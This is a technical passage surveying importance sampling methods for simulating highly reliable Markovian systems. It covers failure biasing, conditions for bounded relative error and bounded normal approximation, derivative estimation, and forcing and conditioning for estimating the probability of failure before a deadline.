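Shahabuddin's main theorem concerns γ. For any system that satisfies the conditions of the standard model, the variance of one record under balanced failure biasing is a₁ε²ʳ to leading order, where a₁ is a positive constant and r is the order of γ. Nakayama, who restates the theorem, gives the resulting relative error for one cycle:

$$\frac{\sqrt{a_1\varepsilon^{2r}}}{a_0\varepsilon^{r}}=\frac{\sqrt{a_1}}{a_0}.$$

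This does not depend on ε. The simulated chain barely changes as ε shrinks, because its probabilities depend on the number of failure transitions, the repair rates and ρ. The mean number of steps per cycle therefore also stays bounded, so the guarantee covers computing time too.

According to Nicola and colleagues, balanced failure biasing also has bounded relative error for the expected time down in a cycle. This property carries over to the estimates of steady-state unavailability and mean time to failure when the program estimates the rare part of each ratio with balanced failure biasing and the other part with direct simulation.

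Simple failure biasing has bounded relative error for balanced systems, in which all failure transitions have probabilities of the same order. A system is balanced, for example, if every component fails at a rate proportional to ε and the probabilities of failure propagation do not depend on ε. Shahabuddin gave an example of an unbalanced system for which the relative error is unbounded. *A Characterization of the Simple Failure-Biasing Method for Simulations of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* then identified the unbalanced systems for which it is bounded, and *General Conditions for Bounded Relative Error in Simulations of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* (1996) extended the analysis to a much wider class of schemes.

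Shahabuddin proved his results with matrix algebra, a natural approach because the second moment, like γ, solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The equations for the second moment have P(x, y)²/Q(x, y) in place of P(x, y). Nakayama found the matrix analysis tedious for derivatives and developed a simpler argument based on counting failure paths.

### The proof by counting paths

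The goal is to show that the second moment, the sum of P(path)²/Q(path) over all failure paths, has the same order as γ². Paths can be arbitrarily long because components may fail and be repaired many times before the system fails. The proof groups paths by the order of their original probability, then shows that each group is finite and that the groups' contributions shrink fast enough for the sum to converge.

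Start with the changed probabilities. The model has finitely many states, so the number of failure transitions out of any state is at most some number M, and each failure has probability at least ρ/M under Q. A repair has probability 1 − ρ times its share of the total repair rate. That share is a constant because the repair rates do not depend on ε. So there is a number q > 0, the same for all ε, such that every possible step has probability at least q under Q. A path of n steps then satisfies

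$$Q(\text{path})\ge q^{\,n}.$$

Under the original probabilities, the order of a path is the sum of the orders of its steps. The first step leaves state 0 and may have order 0. Every later failure has order at least 1, because the model assumes that some repair is always under way outside state 0 and that component failure rates have order at least 1. A path of order m can therefore contain at most m + 1 failure transitions.

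This also limits the repairs. Let K be the total number of components. Each repair transition returns at least one component to service, and no repair transition breaks another component. After any failure, K repairs in a row would restore the whole system and end the cycle in state 0, so at most K − 1 repairs can come before the next failure. A failure path of order m thus has at most

$$(m+1)+(m+1)(K-1)=(m+1)K$$

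steps. If the model has S states, there are at most S^((m+1)K) such paths.

For small ε, there is also a constant w ≥ 1 such that a step of order d has original probability at most wεᵈ. Multiplying over the steps gives P(path) ≤ w^((m+1)K)·εᵐ for a path of order m. Combining the three bounds, all failure paths of order m together contribute at most

$$S^{(m+1)K}\cdot\frac{w^{2(m+1)K}\,\varepsilon^{2m}}{q^{(m+1)K}}=B^{\,m+1}\varepsilon^{2m},\qquad\text{where } B=\left(\frac{S\,w^2}{q}\right)^{K}.$$

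The lowest order of any failure path is r, the order of γ. Summing from m = r upward gives a geometric series:

$$E_Q\big[(\text{record})^2\big]\le\sum_{m=r}^{\infty}B^{\,m+1}\varepsilon^{2m}=\frac{B^{\,r+1}\varepsilon^{2r}}{1-B\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{if } B\varepsilon^2<1.$$

Once ε is small enough that Bε² is at most 1/2, the second moment is at most 2B^(r+1)ε²ʳ. Since γ² is close to a₀²ε²ʳ, the ratio of the second moment to γ² stays bounded, which completes the proof.

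The model's other two conditions do not affect the bound. The condition that every state is reachable makes γ positive, and the limit on direct jumps from state 0 to a failed state makes r at least 1.

The assumption about repairs matters most. If a state other than 0 had no repair under way, a failure from that state could have order 0. The chain might then go around a loop many times without adding to the order of the path, so neither the number of steps nor the sum would be limited. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore state the theorem for chains without high-probability cycles.

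The proof also explains the results for simple failure biasing. That scheme gives a failure transition from x to y the probability ρP(x, y)/f(x), which is bounded below by a positive constant if all failures out of x have the same order. In state 0 the original probabilities of a balanced system also have order 0, so they need no change. The number q therefore exists for every balanced system, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged. In the example system no such q exists, because an A failure has a probability of only 0.4ε in state 0 and 0.1ε with one A unit down.

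The proof needs only a positive lower bound, independent of ε, on the probability of each step, so the shares do not have to be equal. Nicola and colleagues note, for instance, that Shahabuddin's theorem directly covers a scheme that gives larger fixed shares to groups of failures that bring the system closer to a failed state, and divides each group's share equally among its failures.

The bound on the variance is far too large to use in practice. In the example system, S is 18, K is 7 and q is 0.1, so B exceeds 10¹⁵ even if we set w to 1. The true second moment is close to 8γ². The series also converges only for ε below about 10⁻⁸. The theorem guarantees that the error levels off, but finding the level requires running the simulation or examining the main paths.

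### Unavailability and mean time to failure

Extending the result to downtime takes little more work. The program switches the biasing off at the first system failure, so the weight stops changing there. The record is this weight multiplied by the time D that the system is down during the rest of the cycle. Its second moment is

$$\sum_{\text{failure paths}}\frac{P(\text{path})^2}{Q(\text{path})}\;E\big[D^2\,\big|\,\text{state in which the path ends}\big].$$

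After a system failure, repairs proceed at their usual rates and further failures are rare. The expected value of D² therefore stays below a constant, and the sum has order 2r. The mean of D after a system failure is at least the mean holding time of the first failed state, which does not shrink. The expected downtime per cycle therefore has order r, like γ, and the relative error is again bounded.

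The other part of each ratio needs no biasing. For the mean time to failure, Nakayama reports that Shahabuddin proved the numerator's relative error stays bounded under direct simulation.

### Which component should the designer improve?

A designer often wants to know how the mean time to failure would change if one type of component were more reliable. This is a derivative with respect to a failure rate, and the same biased cycles can provide it. The derivative of a product is the product times the sum of the relative derivatives of its factors, so for a failure rate λ

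$$\frac{\partial P(\text{path})}{\partial\lambda}=P(\text{path})\sum_{\text{steps}}\frac{1}{P(x,y)}\frac{\partial P(x,y)}{\partial\lambda}.$$

The program keeps a running total of the sum on the right and multiplies it by the usual record at the end of the cycle. The average of this product over cycles estimates the derivative of γ.

In the example system, the sum on the path A, A is 2/λ to leading order, where λ is the failure rate of an A unit, because both steps have probabilities proportional to λ. The derivative estimator on that path is a constant times the estimator of γ and has the same relative error.

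Nakayama found that under direct simulation, the relative error in estimating the derivative of γ with respect to any component's failure rate grows without bound as ε shrinks. The error grows no faster than the error for γ itself if the component has one of the largest failure rates or its failure lies on a most likely path to system failure. For other components, the derivative can be much harder to estimate than γ. Under balanced failure biasing, the relative error stays bounded for all these derivatives if the system meets two additional technical conditions.

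He tested this with the SAVE package on a version of the IBM computer system with two processors of each type. Disks in the first cluster were ten times as reliable as the others. Each method simulated a million failures and repairs. In the table, the sensitivity is the failure rate times the derivative of the mean time to failure, and the percentages are half-widths of 99% confidence intervals.

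| Quantity | Numerical solution | Direct simulation | Balanced failure biasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to failure (hours) | 160,900 | 158,800 ± 25.8% | 159,500 ± 6.2% |
| Sensitivity to type A processors | −71,740 | −69,570 ± 54.9% | −70,060 ± 13.4% |
| Sensitivity to disks in the first cluster | −277 | −712 ± 570% | −274 ± 34.6% |

According to the numerical solution, raising the failure rate of type A processors by 1 percent shortens the mean time to failure by about 717 hours, while the same change for the first disk cluster shortens it by less than 3 hours. Direct simulation can show that the processors matter, but its estimate for the disks is useless. Balanced failure biasing gives a usable estimate of both. In relative terms, its interval for the disks is still more than twice as wide as its interval for the processors, because the theorem bounds each error but does not make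 them equal.

Direct simulation accurately estimates the numerator of the ratio for the mean time to failure, but Nicola and colleagues warn that the relative error of the numerator's derivative can grow without bound. The program should therefore use balanced failure biasing for the numerator too when it estimates sensitivities.

### The computing-system benchmark

The unbalanced computer system of 1989 became a standard test. Its processors fail most often, but all four of one type must be down to cause a system failure. Two failed controllers in the same set, or two failed disks in the same cluster, are enough to cause one. One technician repairs failed units in random order, and a repair takes one or two hours on average, depending on how the unit failed.

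Nicola and colleagues report results for balanced failure biasing from 200,000 cycles, half for the numerator of each ratio and half for the denominator. The 90% intervals were ±3.8% for steady-state unavailability and ±6.5% for mean time to failure.

They also compare the method with direct simulation for estimating unavailability. The method reduced the variance by a factor of 167 and the total effort, measured as variance times computing time per cycle, by a factor of 415. Together, these factors would mean that a biased cycle took only about 40 percent as long to simulate as a direct one, which is surprising because biased cycles usually contain more failures and repairs.

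Both factors are probably rough. The failure and repair rates imply that γ is about 5·10⁻⁶. Most system failures come from two disks failing in the same cluster or two controllers failing in the same set. Direct simulation would therefore produce about one system failure in 200,000 cycles, and estimating its variance would take a far longer run.

If nearly all the error comes from the 100,000 biased cycles, the interval of ±3.8% implies a variance per cycle of about 53 times the squared mean. At that variance, about 20,000 biased cycles would give a 95% interval of ±10% for unavailability, while direct simulation would need at least 70 million cycles.

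These results made balanced failure biasing practical enough for a general tool, and a later version of SAVE included it. However, two failures are enough to bring the system down in this benchmark. Nicola and colleagues report that balanced failure biasing did worse than direct simulation on a network with much more redundancy.

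## 1994 to 2010: which failure paths decide the error, and when the confidence interval can be trusted

Shahabuddin proved that balanced failure biasing works on unbalanced systems, but simple failure biasing works on only some of them. In the mid-1990s Nakayama found a general test for whether a biasing method works on a given system. It compares how fast each failure path's probability shrinks in the original chain with how fast it shrinks in the simulated one. Bruno Tuffin then showed that users need stricter conditions to trust the simulation's confidence interval.

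### The most likely paths to failure

When a highly reliable system fails, it nearly always fails in one of a few ways. Nakayama made this precise with a limit theorem. To leading order, a failure path of order k has probability a(path)·εᵏ, where a(path) is a constant. The lowest order of any failure path is r, the order of γ, and only finitely many paths have that order. These are the main paths. Suppose that the system has failed before returning to state 0. As ε goes to 0, the probability that it took a particular path converges to

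$$\frac{a(\text{path})}{\sum_{\text{main paths}}a(\text{path}')}$$

if the path is a main path, and to 0 otherwise. The denominator is the constant a₀ in γ ≈ a₀εʳ.

With n = 4 B units, the example system has two main paths to failure. Four B failures in a row have probability ε³, and two A failures in a row have probability ε³/2. In the limit as ε → 0, two thirds of system failures are therefore losses of all four B units, and one third are losses of both A units. Nearly all failures are losses of the B units when there are three of them, and losses of the A units when there are five B units.

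The proof uses the grouping of paths by order from the previous section. Each group is finite, and the combined probability of all groups above order r is negligible compared with εʳ. Nakayama cites an earlier use of this idea by Gnedenko and Solovyev, who called it the "main event" in 1975 but considered only balanced systems in which one failure does not cause others.

At realistic failure rates, the limiting result holds only approximately. With five B units and ε = 0.01, the path A, A accounts for about 88 percent of γ. Most of the rest comes from paths on which a B unit also fails.

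### A condition on each failure path

The main paths determine γ, but the variance can depend on other paths too. The second moment of one record is the sum of P(path)²/Q(path) over all failure paths. No term is negative, so bounded relative error requires every single term to stay in proportion to γ² or shrink faster. If a path has order k under P and order ℓ under Q, its term has order 2k − ℓ. Since γ² has order 2r, the requirement is

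$$\ell\le 2k-2r.$$

In *General Conditions for Bounded Relative Error in Simulations of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*, Nakayama proved a necessary condition for any importance sampling scheme to have bounded relative error. He also proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a class of schemes that included every failure biasing method then in the literature. Blanchet and colleagues give the inequality above as a necessary and sufficient condition for schemes in which every transition of order d under P has order at most d under Q.

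For these schemes, only paths of order r to 2r − 1 need checking. There are finitely many of them, so if each term is small enough, so is their sum. The remaining paths have order k ≥ 2r, and their weight P/Q has order 0 or higher, so each term, P times the weight, has order at least k. A geometric series bounds the sum of these terms, much as in the proof for balanced failure biasing.

(Blanchet and colleagues and Tuffin and colleagues also mention the bound in passing as 2k − r. This must be a slip, because direct simulation would then pass the test. It has ℓ = k, and k is never more than 2k − r.)

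The condition requires the simulation to take every main path with a probability that does not shrink, because k = r gives ℓ ≤ 0. For a path one order rarer than the main paths, the condition allows the probability under Q to shrink as fast as ε². Balanced failure biasing always meets the condition, because every failure path has order 0 under Q.

In the example system, simple failure biasing passes or fails depending on the number of B units. That number changes the order of γ but not the order of the path A, A, which is 3 under P and 2 under Q.

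| B units | Order of γ | Highest order allowed for A, A under Q | Actual order under Q | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | bounded |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | bounded |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | unbounded |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | unbounded |

Adding redundancy among the B units makes the system more reliable but worsens the simulation, because the B units then seldom cause a system failure and the poorly sampled A units matter more.

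### Secondary paths

*A Characterization of the Simple Failure-Biasing Method* stresses in its abstract that examining the most likely paths is not enough. For example, a cooling system might have two pumps and a valve. The main pump fails at rate ε. The standby pump runs only while the main pump is down, and then fails at rate ε². The valve fails at rate ε⁴. Each repair has rate 1, and the system fails when both pumps are down or the valve fails.

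The main path is the loss of both pumps, with probability ε². Simple failure biasing samples it well. The main pump nearly always fails first, and the standby pump's failure then gets almost all of the probability ρ, so the path has probability close to ρ under Q. With ρ = 0.5, its term in the second moment is 2γ².

In state 0 the valve fails first with probability ε³. Simple failure biasing does not change the probabilities in state 0, so this one-step path has order 3 under both P and Q. This violates the condition, which allows an order of at most 2 · 3 − 2 · 2 = 2 under Q. The path adds ε³, or about γ²/ε, to the second moment. At ε = 0.01 the valve causes 1 percent of system failures but contributes about 98 percent of the second moment.

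Finding out whether such a path exists is hard in a large model. In the path-counting proof, the upper bound on the number of paths of order k is S^((k+1)K). For order 3 in the example system with five B units, this exceeds 10³⁵, although only one such path exists. But a program does not have to list the paths. The orders of a path are sums over its steps, so finding r and finding the smallest value of 2k − ℓ are both shortest-path problems, which standard algorithms solve quickly on a network of moderate size. However, this network has one node per state, and analysts use simulation when there are too many states to list.

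### Which derivatives are easy to estimate

Nakayama applied the same analysis to derivatives of γ. As noted earlier, direct simulation estimates the derivative with respect to a component's failure rate about as well as γ itself if the component has one of the largest failure rates or can fail on a main path. He notes that the second property is hard to check in large models and offers an equivalent test based on sensitivities (failure rate times derivative). A component passes exactly when its sensitivity has the lowest order, so the derivatives that matter most to a designer are also the easiest to estimate.

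His example is the system from the previous sections with two pairs of components that fail at rate ε and a single component that fails at rate ε³ and brings the system down by itself. With the earlier correction for γ and ρ = 0.5, his formulas give the following numbers of cycles needed for an interval of ±10%.

| Quantity | Direct simulation, ε = 0.01 | Direct simulation, ε = 0.001 | Balanced failure biasing, any small ε |
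|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 38,000 | 380,000 | 3,100 |
| Derivative for a paired component | 190,000 | 1.9 million | 17,000 |
| Derivative for the single component | 15 million | 1.5 billion | 770 |

The derivative that is hardest to estimate by direct simulation is the easiest to estimate with balanced failure biasing. Each record is multiplied by a sum of relative derivatives, which is usually on the order of 1/λ if a component with failure rate λ fails on the path. For the single component, the sum is about 1/ε³. Direct simulation takes the one-step path with probability only ε²/4, so its estimate depends on very rare and very large records. Balanced failure biasing takes the same path in a third of all cycles.

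The argument for the general result is similar. Under balanced failure biasing, no failure path's probability shrinks. The extra factor on a path then affects the second moment and the squared derivative in the same way, so the ratio of the second moment to the squared derivative stays bounded.

Nakayama needs two conditions to rule out cancellation between leading terms. If no component's failure causes others to fail, the conditions only require that at least two component types share the largest order of failure rate. The example system with A and B units does not meet this requirement, because only the B units fail at a rate of order 1.

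### A derivative can be easier than γ

*A Characterization of the Simple Failure-Biasing Method* also shows by example that simple failure biasing can estimate a derivative with bounded relative error even when it cannot do so for γ. The cooling system behaves this way when the derivative is taken with respect to λ, the failure rate of the standby pump. The path through both pumps has probability close to λ, so the derivative of γ is close to 1. On that path, the program records (λ/ρ) · (1/λ) = 1/ρ. The path on which the valve fails first does not depend on λ, so it contributes 0 to the derivative.

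The relative variance of the derivative estimator (its variance divided by the square of its mean) is therefore close to 1/ρ − 1, which is 1 at ρ = 0.5. About 384 cycles then estimate the derivative to within ±10% at every small ε. Estimating γ to the same precision takes about 38,000 cycles at ε = 0.01 and ten times as many at ε = 0.001, so a narrow confidence interval for a derivative is not evidence that the same run has estimated γ well.

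The mean time to failure can be written as a ratio, and Nakayama proved in *On Derivative Estimation of the Mean Time to Failure* (1998) that direct simulation can also fail when estimating derivatives of the numerator.

The example system with five B units shows why. To leading order, the numerator is 1/(5ε + 2λ), where λ is the failure rate of an A unit, so its derivative with respect to λ is about −0.08/ε². Only a fraction 0.4ε of cycles start with an A failure, but on those cycles the program records about 1/(5ε) · 1/ε² = 0.2/ε³. The relative variance is then about 2.5/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks. Balanced failure biasing starts half of all cycles with an A failure, which keeps the relative error bounded. Under certain conditions, the relative error also stays bounded for the derivative of the mean time to failure.

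### Runs that report too small an error

Nakayama and Tuffin note that with bounded relative error, the sample size needed for a given relative precision stays bounded. But Blanchet and colleagues point out that this reasoning uses the true variance, which the user does not know. The program estimates the variance from the same cycles as γ, and the variance is often harder to estimate because rare records affect it more.

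According to Tuffin and colleagues, in the typical case a run has a high probability of missing the decisive paths, which makes the sample variance orders of magnitude too small. The sample variance is enormous in the rare run that includes one of these paths. It is correct on average, but most users get a value that is far too small.

The cooling system shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a user runs simple failure biasing for a million cycles at ε = 0.01. The valve fails first about once in a million cycles, so 37 percent of such runs never include this event. In those runs, the confidence interval is ±0.2 percent around an estimate that is about 1 percent too low, so it misses γ by a wide margin. A run of 10,000 cycles would also miss the event, but its interval would be ±2 percent, so an error of 1 percent would do little harm.

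A longer run can therefore have a less trustworthy confidence interval than a short one, and Nakayama's condition shows when this can happen. Missing a path of order k shifts the estimate by a fraction of roughly ε^(k−r). With N cycles, the reported relative error is roughly 1/√N, so the shift starts to matter when N reaches about 1/ε^(2k−2r). The path starts to appear in the run when N reaches about 1/ε^ℓ. If ℓ is at most 2k − 2r, the path appears by the time its absence would matter. If ℓ is larger, the interval is too narrow for run lengths between these two values, and the problem is not visible in the output. For the valve, this range is from about 10,000 to a million cycles.

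### Bounded normal approximation

The usual 95% interval also relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many records is approximately normal. The approximation needs more cycles when the records are very skewed. Let Y be one record, with mean γ and standard deviation σ. The Berry–Esseen inequality bounds the difference between the true distribution function F_N of the standardized average of N records and the normal distribution function Φ:

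$$|F_N(x)-\Phi(x)|\le\frac{a}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{E|Y-\gamma|^3}{\sigma^3},$$

where a is a constant that does not depend on the distribution of Y. The coverage of a confidence interval is the probability that it contains the true value. It differs from the nominal 95 percent by at most twice the largest difference between F_N and Φ.

Tuffin (1999), in *Bounded Normal Approximation in Simulations of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*, therefore required the second fraction to stay bounded as ε goes to 0, which means that the third moment is at most a constant multiple of the variance to the power 3/2. An estimator with this property has bounded normal approximation. If some number of cycles makes the normal approximation good at one value of ε, a constant multiple of that number is enough at every smaller ε.

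Tuffin gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the property and found that it is stricter than bounded relative error. Sandmann (2007) showed that it is also stricter for importance sampling estimators of rare-event probabilities in general.

One direction has a short proof. The records are never negative, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E[Y^2]^2\le E[Y]\,E[Y^3].$$

Suppose that the relative error σ/γ grew without bound. Then γ would be negligible compared with σ, so E[Y²] would be close to σ². With bounded normal approximation, E[Y³] would be at most about Cσ³ for a constant C. Up to a factor close to 1, the inequality would then give σ⁴ ≤ γCσ³, so σ/γ would be at most about C. This contradicts the assumption, so bounded normal approximation implies bounded relative error.

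### The example system with three B units

The example system with n = 3 shows that the converse is false. All three B units fail in a row with probability 1 · 2ε · ε/2 = ε², so γ has order 2. The path A, A has probability (2/3)ε · ε² = (2/3)ε³, which is only a fraction (2/3)ε of γ, or 0.67 percent at ε = 0.01.

Under simple failure biasing with ρ = 0.5, the path of three B failures has probability 1/4. An A unit fails first with probability (2/3)ε, and the second A unit then fails with probability 0.5 · ε/3 = ε/6, so the path A, A has probability ε²/9. The two paths contribute the following to the moments of one record.

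| Path | Probability under Q | Record | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three B failures | 1/4 | 4ε² | 4ε⁴ | 16ε⁶ |
| A, A | ε²/9 | 6ε | 4ε⁴ | 24ε⁵ |

All other paths contribute less to each moment as ε goes to 0. The second moment is 8ε⁴ and the variance is 7ε⁴, or 7γ², so the relative error is bounded. About 2,700 cycles should give ±10% at every small ε.

The third moment has order 5, but σ³ has order 6. Their ratio is about 1.3/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks, so bounded normal approximation fails. At ε = 0.01 the ratio is 130, and the inequality guarantees a coverage error below 5 percentage points only after about 17 million cycles. This figure uses a = 0.8, a value that Tuffin and colleagues cite for the version with known σ.

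The true coverage is much better than this guarantee. A run of 10,000 cycles at ε = 0.01 has a 90 percent chance of missing A, A. When that happens, the estimated relative variance is about 3 instead of 7, but the interval is still roughly ±3.4 percent, so the missing 0.67 percent hardly matters. If we treat the contribution of the B failures as normal and account for how often A, A appears, a 95 percent interval contains γ in about 94 percent of such runs.

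Coverage is lowest, at about 92 percent, near 90,000 cycles, where the path A, A appears once on average. More than a third of these runs still miss the path, and the interval is now only about ±1.1 percent. Coverage recovers as the runs get longer. For smaller ε, the dip is just as deep and occurs at about 9/ε² cycles. With bounded normal approximation, the coverage error at that run length would vanish as ε goes to 0.

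A loss of three percentage points is minor in most applications. But the pattern may explain why, in 1989, coverage fell short only in the longest and most precise runs. Goyal and colleagues suspected that these runs were missing less likely failures, which would produce the same kind of dip.

### Ranking the properties

In a 2004 paper on numerical problems in these simulations, Tuffin continued this work by defining two properties in terms of how often the simulation takes certain paths. A scheme has good estimation of the mean if the probability of taking the paths that make up the leading term of γ does not shrink as failures become rarer. If this also holds for the paths that make up the leading term of the variance, the scheme has good estimation of the variance. In 2006, Tuffin and colleagues added a still stricter property, that the sample variance has bounded relative error as an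 estimate of the true variance. This property depends on the fourth moment of a record.

The properties form a single ranking for failure biasing schemes, and each is strictly stronger than the next. The ranking follows from limits on ℓ, the order of a path under Q. A path of order k contributes Q(path) · (P(path)/Q(path))ʲ to the j-th moment, which has order jk − (j − 1)ℓ. For the j-th moment to stay in proportion to γʲ, this must be at least jr, so

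$$\ell\le\frac{j}{j-1}\,(k-r).$$

Blanchet and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient for their class of schemes. The table lists the properties from strongest to weakest, with the limits that apply when the variance has the same order as γ².

| Property | Limit on ℓ for a path of order k |
|---|---|
| Bounded relative error of the sample variance | at most (4/3)(k − r) |
| Bounded normal approximation | at most (3/2)(k − r) |
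| Good estimation of the variance | below 2(k − r), or 0 if k = r |
| Bounded relative error | at most 2(k − r) |
| Good estimation of the mean | 0 if k = r, no limit otherwise |

With three B units, the path A, A has k − r = 1 and ℓ = 2. It exactly meets the limit for bounded relative error but fails the three stricter limits.

Queueing researchers often use asymptotic optimality instead, which requires the logarithm of the second moment divided by the logarithm of γ to approach 2. This is weaker than bounded relative error in general, but the two are equivalent in the reliability model because both moments are proportional to powers of ε to leading order. If γ has order ε^r and the second moment has order ε^s, the ratio of logarithms approaches s/r. This equals 2 only if s = 2r, which is also the condition for bounded relative error.

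The strictest properties can depend on events too rare for a simulation to include in practice. Tuffin and colleagues use a system with two component types and two units of each to show that bounded normal approximation does not imply a reliable sample variance. The system's main path has order 6. Another path has order 14 under P, so k − r is 8, and order 12 under simple failure biasing. That meets the limit of 12 for bounded normal approximation but exceeds the limit of 10⅔ for the sample variance. Even at ε = 0.1, the simulation would take this path about once in two trillion cycles. Missing it does no practical harm, because it accounts for only about a hundred-millionth of γ.

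Balanced failure biasing has every property in the table, because ℓ is 0 for all failure paths, but it is not always more efficient. For the example system with three B units, it samples the path of three B failures with probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/32, which gives a relative variance of 31. The true relative variance for simple failure biasing is 7, so balanced failure biasing needs about 4.4 times as many cycles for the same precision. A user who compared the two schemes in short test runs would usually estimate relative variances of 31 for balanced and 3 for simple failure biasing, and conclude that simple failure biasing was ten times better.

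## 1984 to 2004: failure before a deadline

The probability γ does not account for time. A user who needs a system to last through a mission wants to know the probability that it fails by a fixed time t, which engineers call the unreliability. It equals Pr[T_F ≤ t], where T_F is again the time of the first system failure, and depends on both the sequence of states and how long the system stays in each.

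Failure biasing changes only the sequence of states, so it does not make the first failure happen sooner. In the example system with five B units and ε = 10⁻⁴, with the mean repair time as the unit of time, the total failure rate in state 0 is Λ = 5ε + 2ε², or about 5·10⁻⁴. The first component failure therefore takes about 2,000 time units on average. If the deadline is t = 10, the probability that any component fails in time is 1 − exp(−Λt), or about 0.5 percent. About 199 of every 200 runs therefore record 0, however well the program biases the later steps.

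For this system we can work out the answer by hand. Nearly all system failures still follow the path A, A. An A unit fails at total rate 2ε², and its partner then fails at rate ε² until the repair is done. Integrating over the time of the first failure gives

$$\Pr[T_F\le t]\approx\int_0^t 2\varepsilon^2\left(\int_0^{t-s}\varepsilon^2e^{-u}\,du\right)ds=2\varepsilon^4\,(t-1+e^{-t}),$$

which is 1.8·10⁻¹⁵ at t = 10. The order is 4, while γ has order 3, because a component failure within a fixed time is itself an event of order 1.

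### Forcing

Lewis and Böhm's forced transitions, mentioned earlier, solve this problem. The program draws the time of the first component failure from its exponential distribution cut off at t:

$$\text{density of } s=\frac{\Lambda e^{-\Lambda s}}{1-e^{-\Lambda t}},\qquad 0\le s\le t.$$

The original density is Λe^(−Λs), so the likelihood ratio is 1 − exp(−Λt) for every s. Forcing therefore multiplies the weight by a constant, which itself adds no variance. One run that combines forcing with balanced failure biasing goes as follows.

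1. Draw a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and set the clock to s = −ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−Λt)))/Λ. Start with the weight 1 − e^(−Λt).
2. Choose which component fails by balanced failure biasing, and multiply the weight by P/Q for that step.
3. Draw the time spent in the new state from its original distribution. If the clock passes t, stop and record 0.
4. Otherwise choose the next transition by balanced failure biasing and update the weight. If the system fails, stop and record the weight. If not, go back to step 3.

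If the chain returns to state 0, the program can force the next failure into the remaining time or draw its time as usual. When estimating the expected fraction of time that the system is up, Goyal and colleagues recommend turning forcing off after a set number of visits to state 0. Runs for this estimate continue after a system failure, so constant forcing could make a run very long and consist of extremely unlikely events.

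In the example, the starting weight is 0.005. The simulation takes the path A, A with probability 1/8, and the second failure comes before the deadline in nine of ten such runs. The relative variance is therefore about 1/0.1125 − 1, or 7.9.

### Averaging over the time in state 0

The other remedy is conditioning, which replaces a random outcome by its probability given the rest of the run. The program simulates the sequence of states until the system fails and draws the holding times in every state except 0. Let H be the sum of these times and n₀ the number of visits to state 0. The total time in state 0 is then a sum of n₀ independent exponential times with rate Λ, which has an Erlang distribution. The program records

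$$L(\text{path})\cdot\Pr\big[\text{Erlang}(n_0,\Lambda)\le t-H\big],$$

or 0 if H exceeds t. With a single visit to state 0, the probability is 1 − exp(−Λ(t − H)).

Sheldon Ross and Zvi Schechner had proposed averaging over some or all of the holding times. Goyal and colleagues average only over the holding times in state 0, because these make up most of the elapsed time and the formula is simple. They prove that conditioning never has a larger variance than failure biasing alone. No such theorem compares conditioning with forcing, but conditioning is more convenient when the user wants results for several deadlines. One set of runs gives all the estimates, which always increase with the deadline t. Forcing requires new holding times and a separate weight for each deadline, so sampling error can make the estimated failure probability lower for a later deadline than for an earlier one.

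The table shows the approximate number of runs needed for a 95% interval of ±10% in the example system with t = 10 and ρ = 0.5.

| Method | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 2·10¹⁷ | 2·10²¹ |
| Forcing only | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Balanced failure biasing only | 680,000 | 6.8 million |
| Balanced failure biasing with forcing | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Balanced failure biasing with conditioning | 2,700 | 2,700 |

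Most of the gain comes from failure biasing, but without forcing or conditioning the number of runs still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The last two rows do not depend on ε. Nakayama and Shahabuddin (2004), in *Quick Simulation Methods for Estimating the Unreliability of Regenerative Models*, prove that failure biasing with forcing has bounded relative error when the deadline is short, meaning that t stays fixed as ε goes to 0. Nicola and colleagues report the same property for the expected fraction of time the system is down before t, again with balanced failure biasing. They know only of experiments for the probability that this fraction exceeds a given limit.

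A fixed deadline limits the length of a run. The total transition rate out of any state stays below a constant as ε shrinks, so the number of transitions after the forced failure is at most a Poisson variable with a fixed mean, and the weight cannot build up over more and more steps.

### Why long deadlines are different

When t is large, a run includes many cycles in which one component fails and is repaired before another fails. These ordinary cycles do not lead to system failure, but each one changes the weight. In the example system, a B unit fails first with probability close to 1 under P and 1/2 under balanced failure biasing, and its repair comes next with the same probabilities. Such a cycle therefore multiplies the weight by about 4 and makes up only a quarter of simulated cycles.

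About one run in a million has ten ordinary cycles in a row, and its weight is then 4¹⁰, about a million. In every other run, at least one of the ten cycles is unusual and the weight is close to 0. The average weight is still 1. *On the Choice of Alternative Measures in Importance Sampling with Markov Chains* states in its abstract that, for any interesting pair of P and Q, the likelihood ratio is close to 0 with probability close to 1 when the path is long enough.

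Glynn (1994), in *Importance Sampling for Markov Chains*, showed that the variance typically grows at least exponentially with the length of the simulated horizon. The second moment of the weight after m steps is the sum of P(path)²/Q(path) over all paths of m steps. This sum comes from raising the matrix with entries P(x, y)²/Q(x, y) to the mth power, so the growth rate depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In the example, both steps of an ordinary cycle have an entry close to 2, so the largest eigenvalue is about 2 and the second moment roughly doubles with every transition.

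To find the cost for a given deadline, suppose that the program forces only the first failure. Ordinary cycles occur at rate Λ in the original system, and each multiplies a path's contribution to the second moment by 4. Averaging over the number of such cycles before the system fails gives

$$\frac{\text{second moment}}{\Pr[T_F\le t]^2}\approx 8\,(1-e^{-\Lambda t})\,\frac{e^{3\Lambda t}-1}{3(\Lambda t)^2}$$

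as long as t is much longer than a repair and much shorter than the mean time to system failure. At ε = 10⁻⁴, an interval of ±10% then takes the following numbers of runs.

| Deadline t | Λt | Direct simulation | Balanced failure biasing with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2·10¹⁴ | 130 million |
| 20,000 | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |

At t = 20,000 the biased simulation is no better than direct simulation, even though the probability that the system fails by then is still only 4·10⁻¹². When the system does fail by then, it first goes through about five ordinary cycles on average. The biased simulation produces five ordinary cycles followed by A, A only once in about 8,000 runs.

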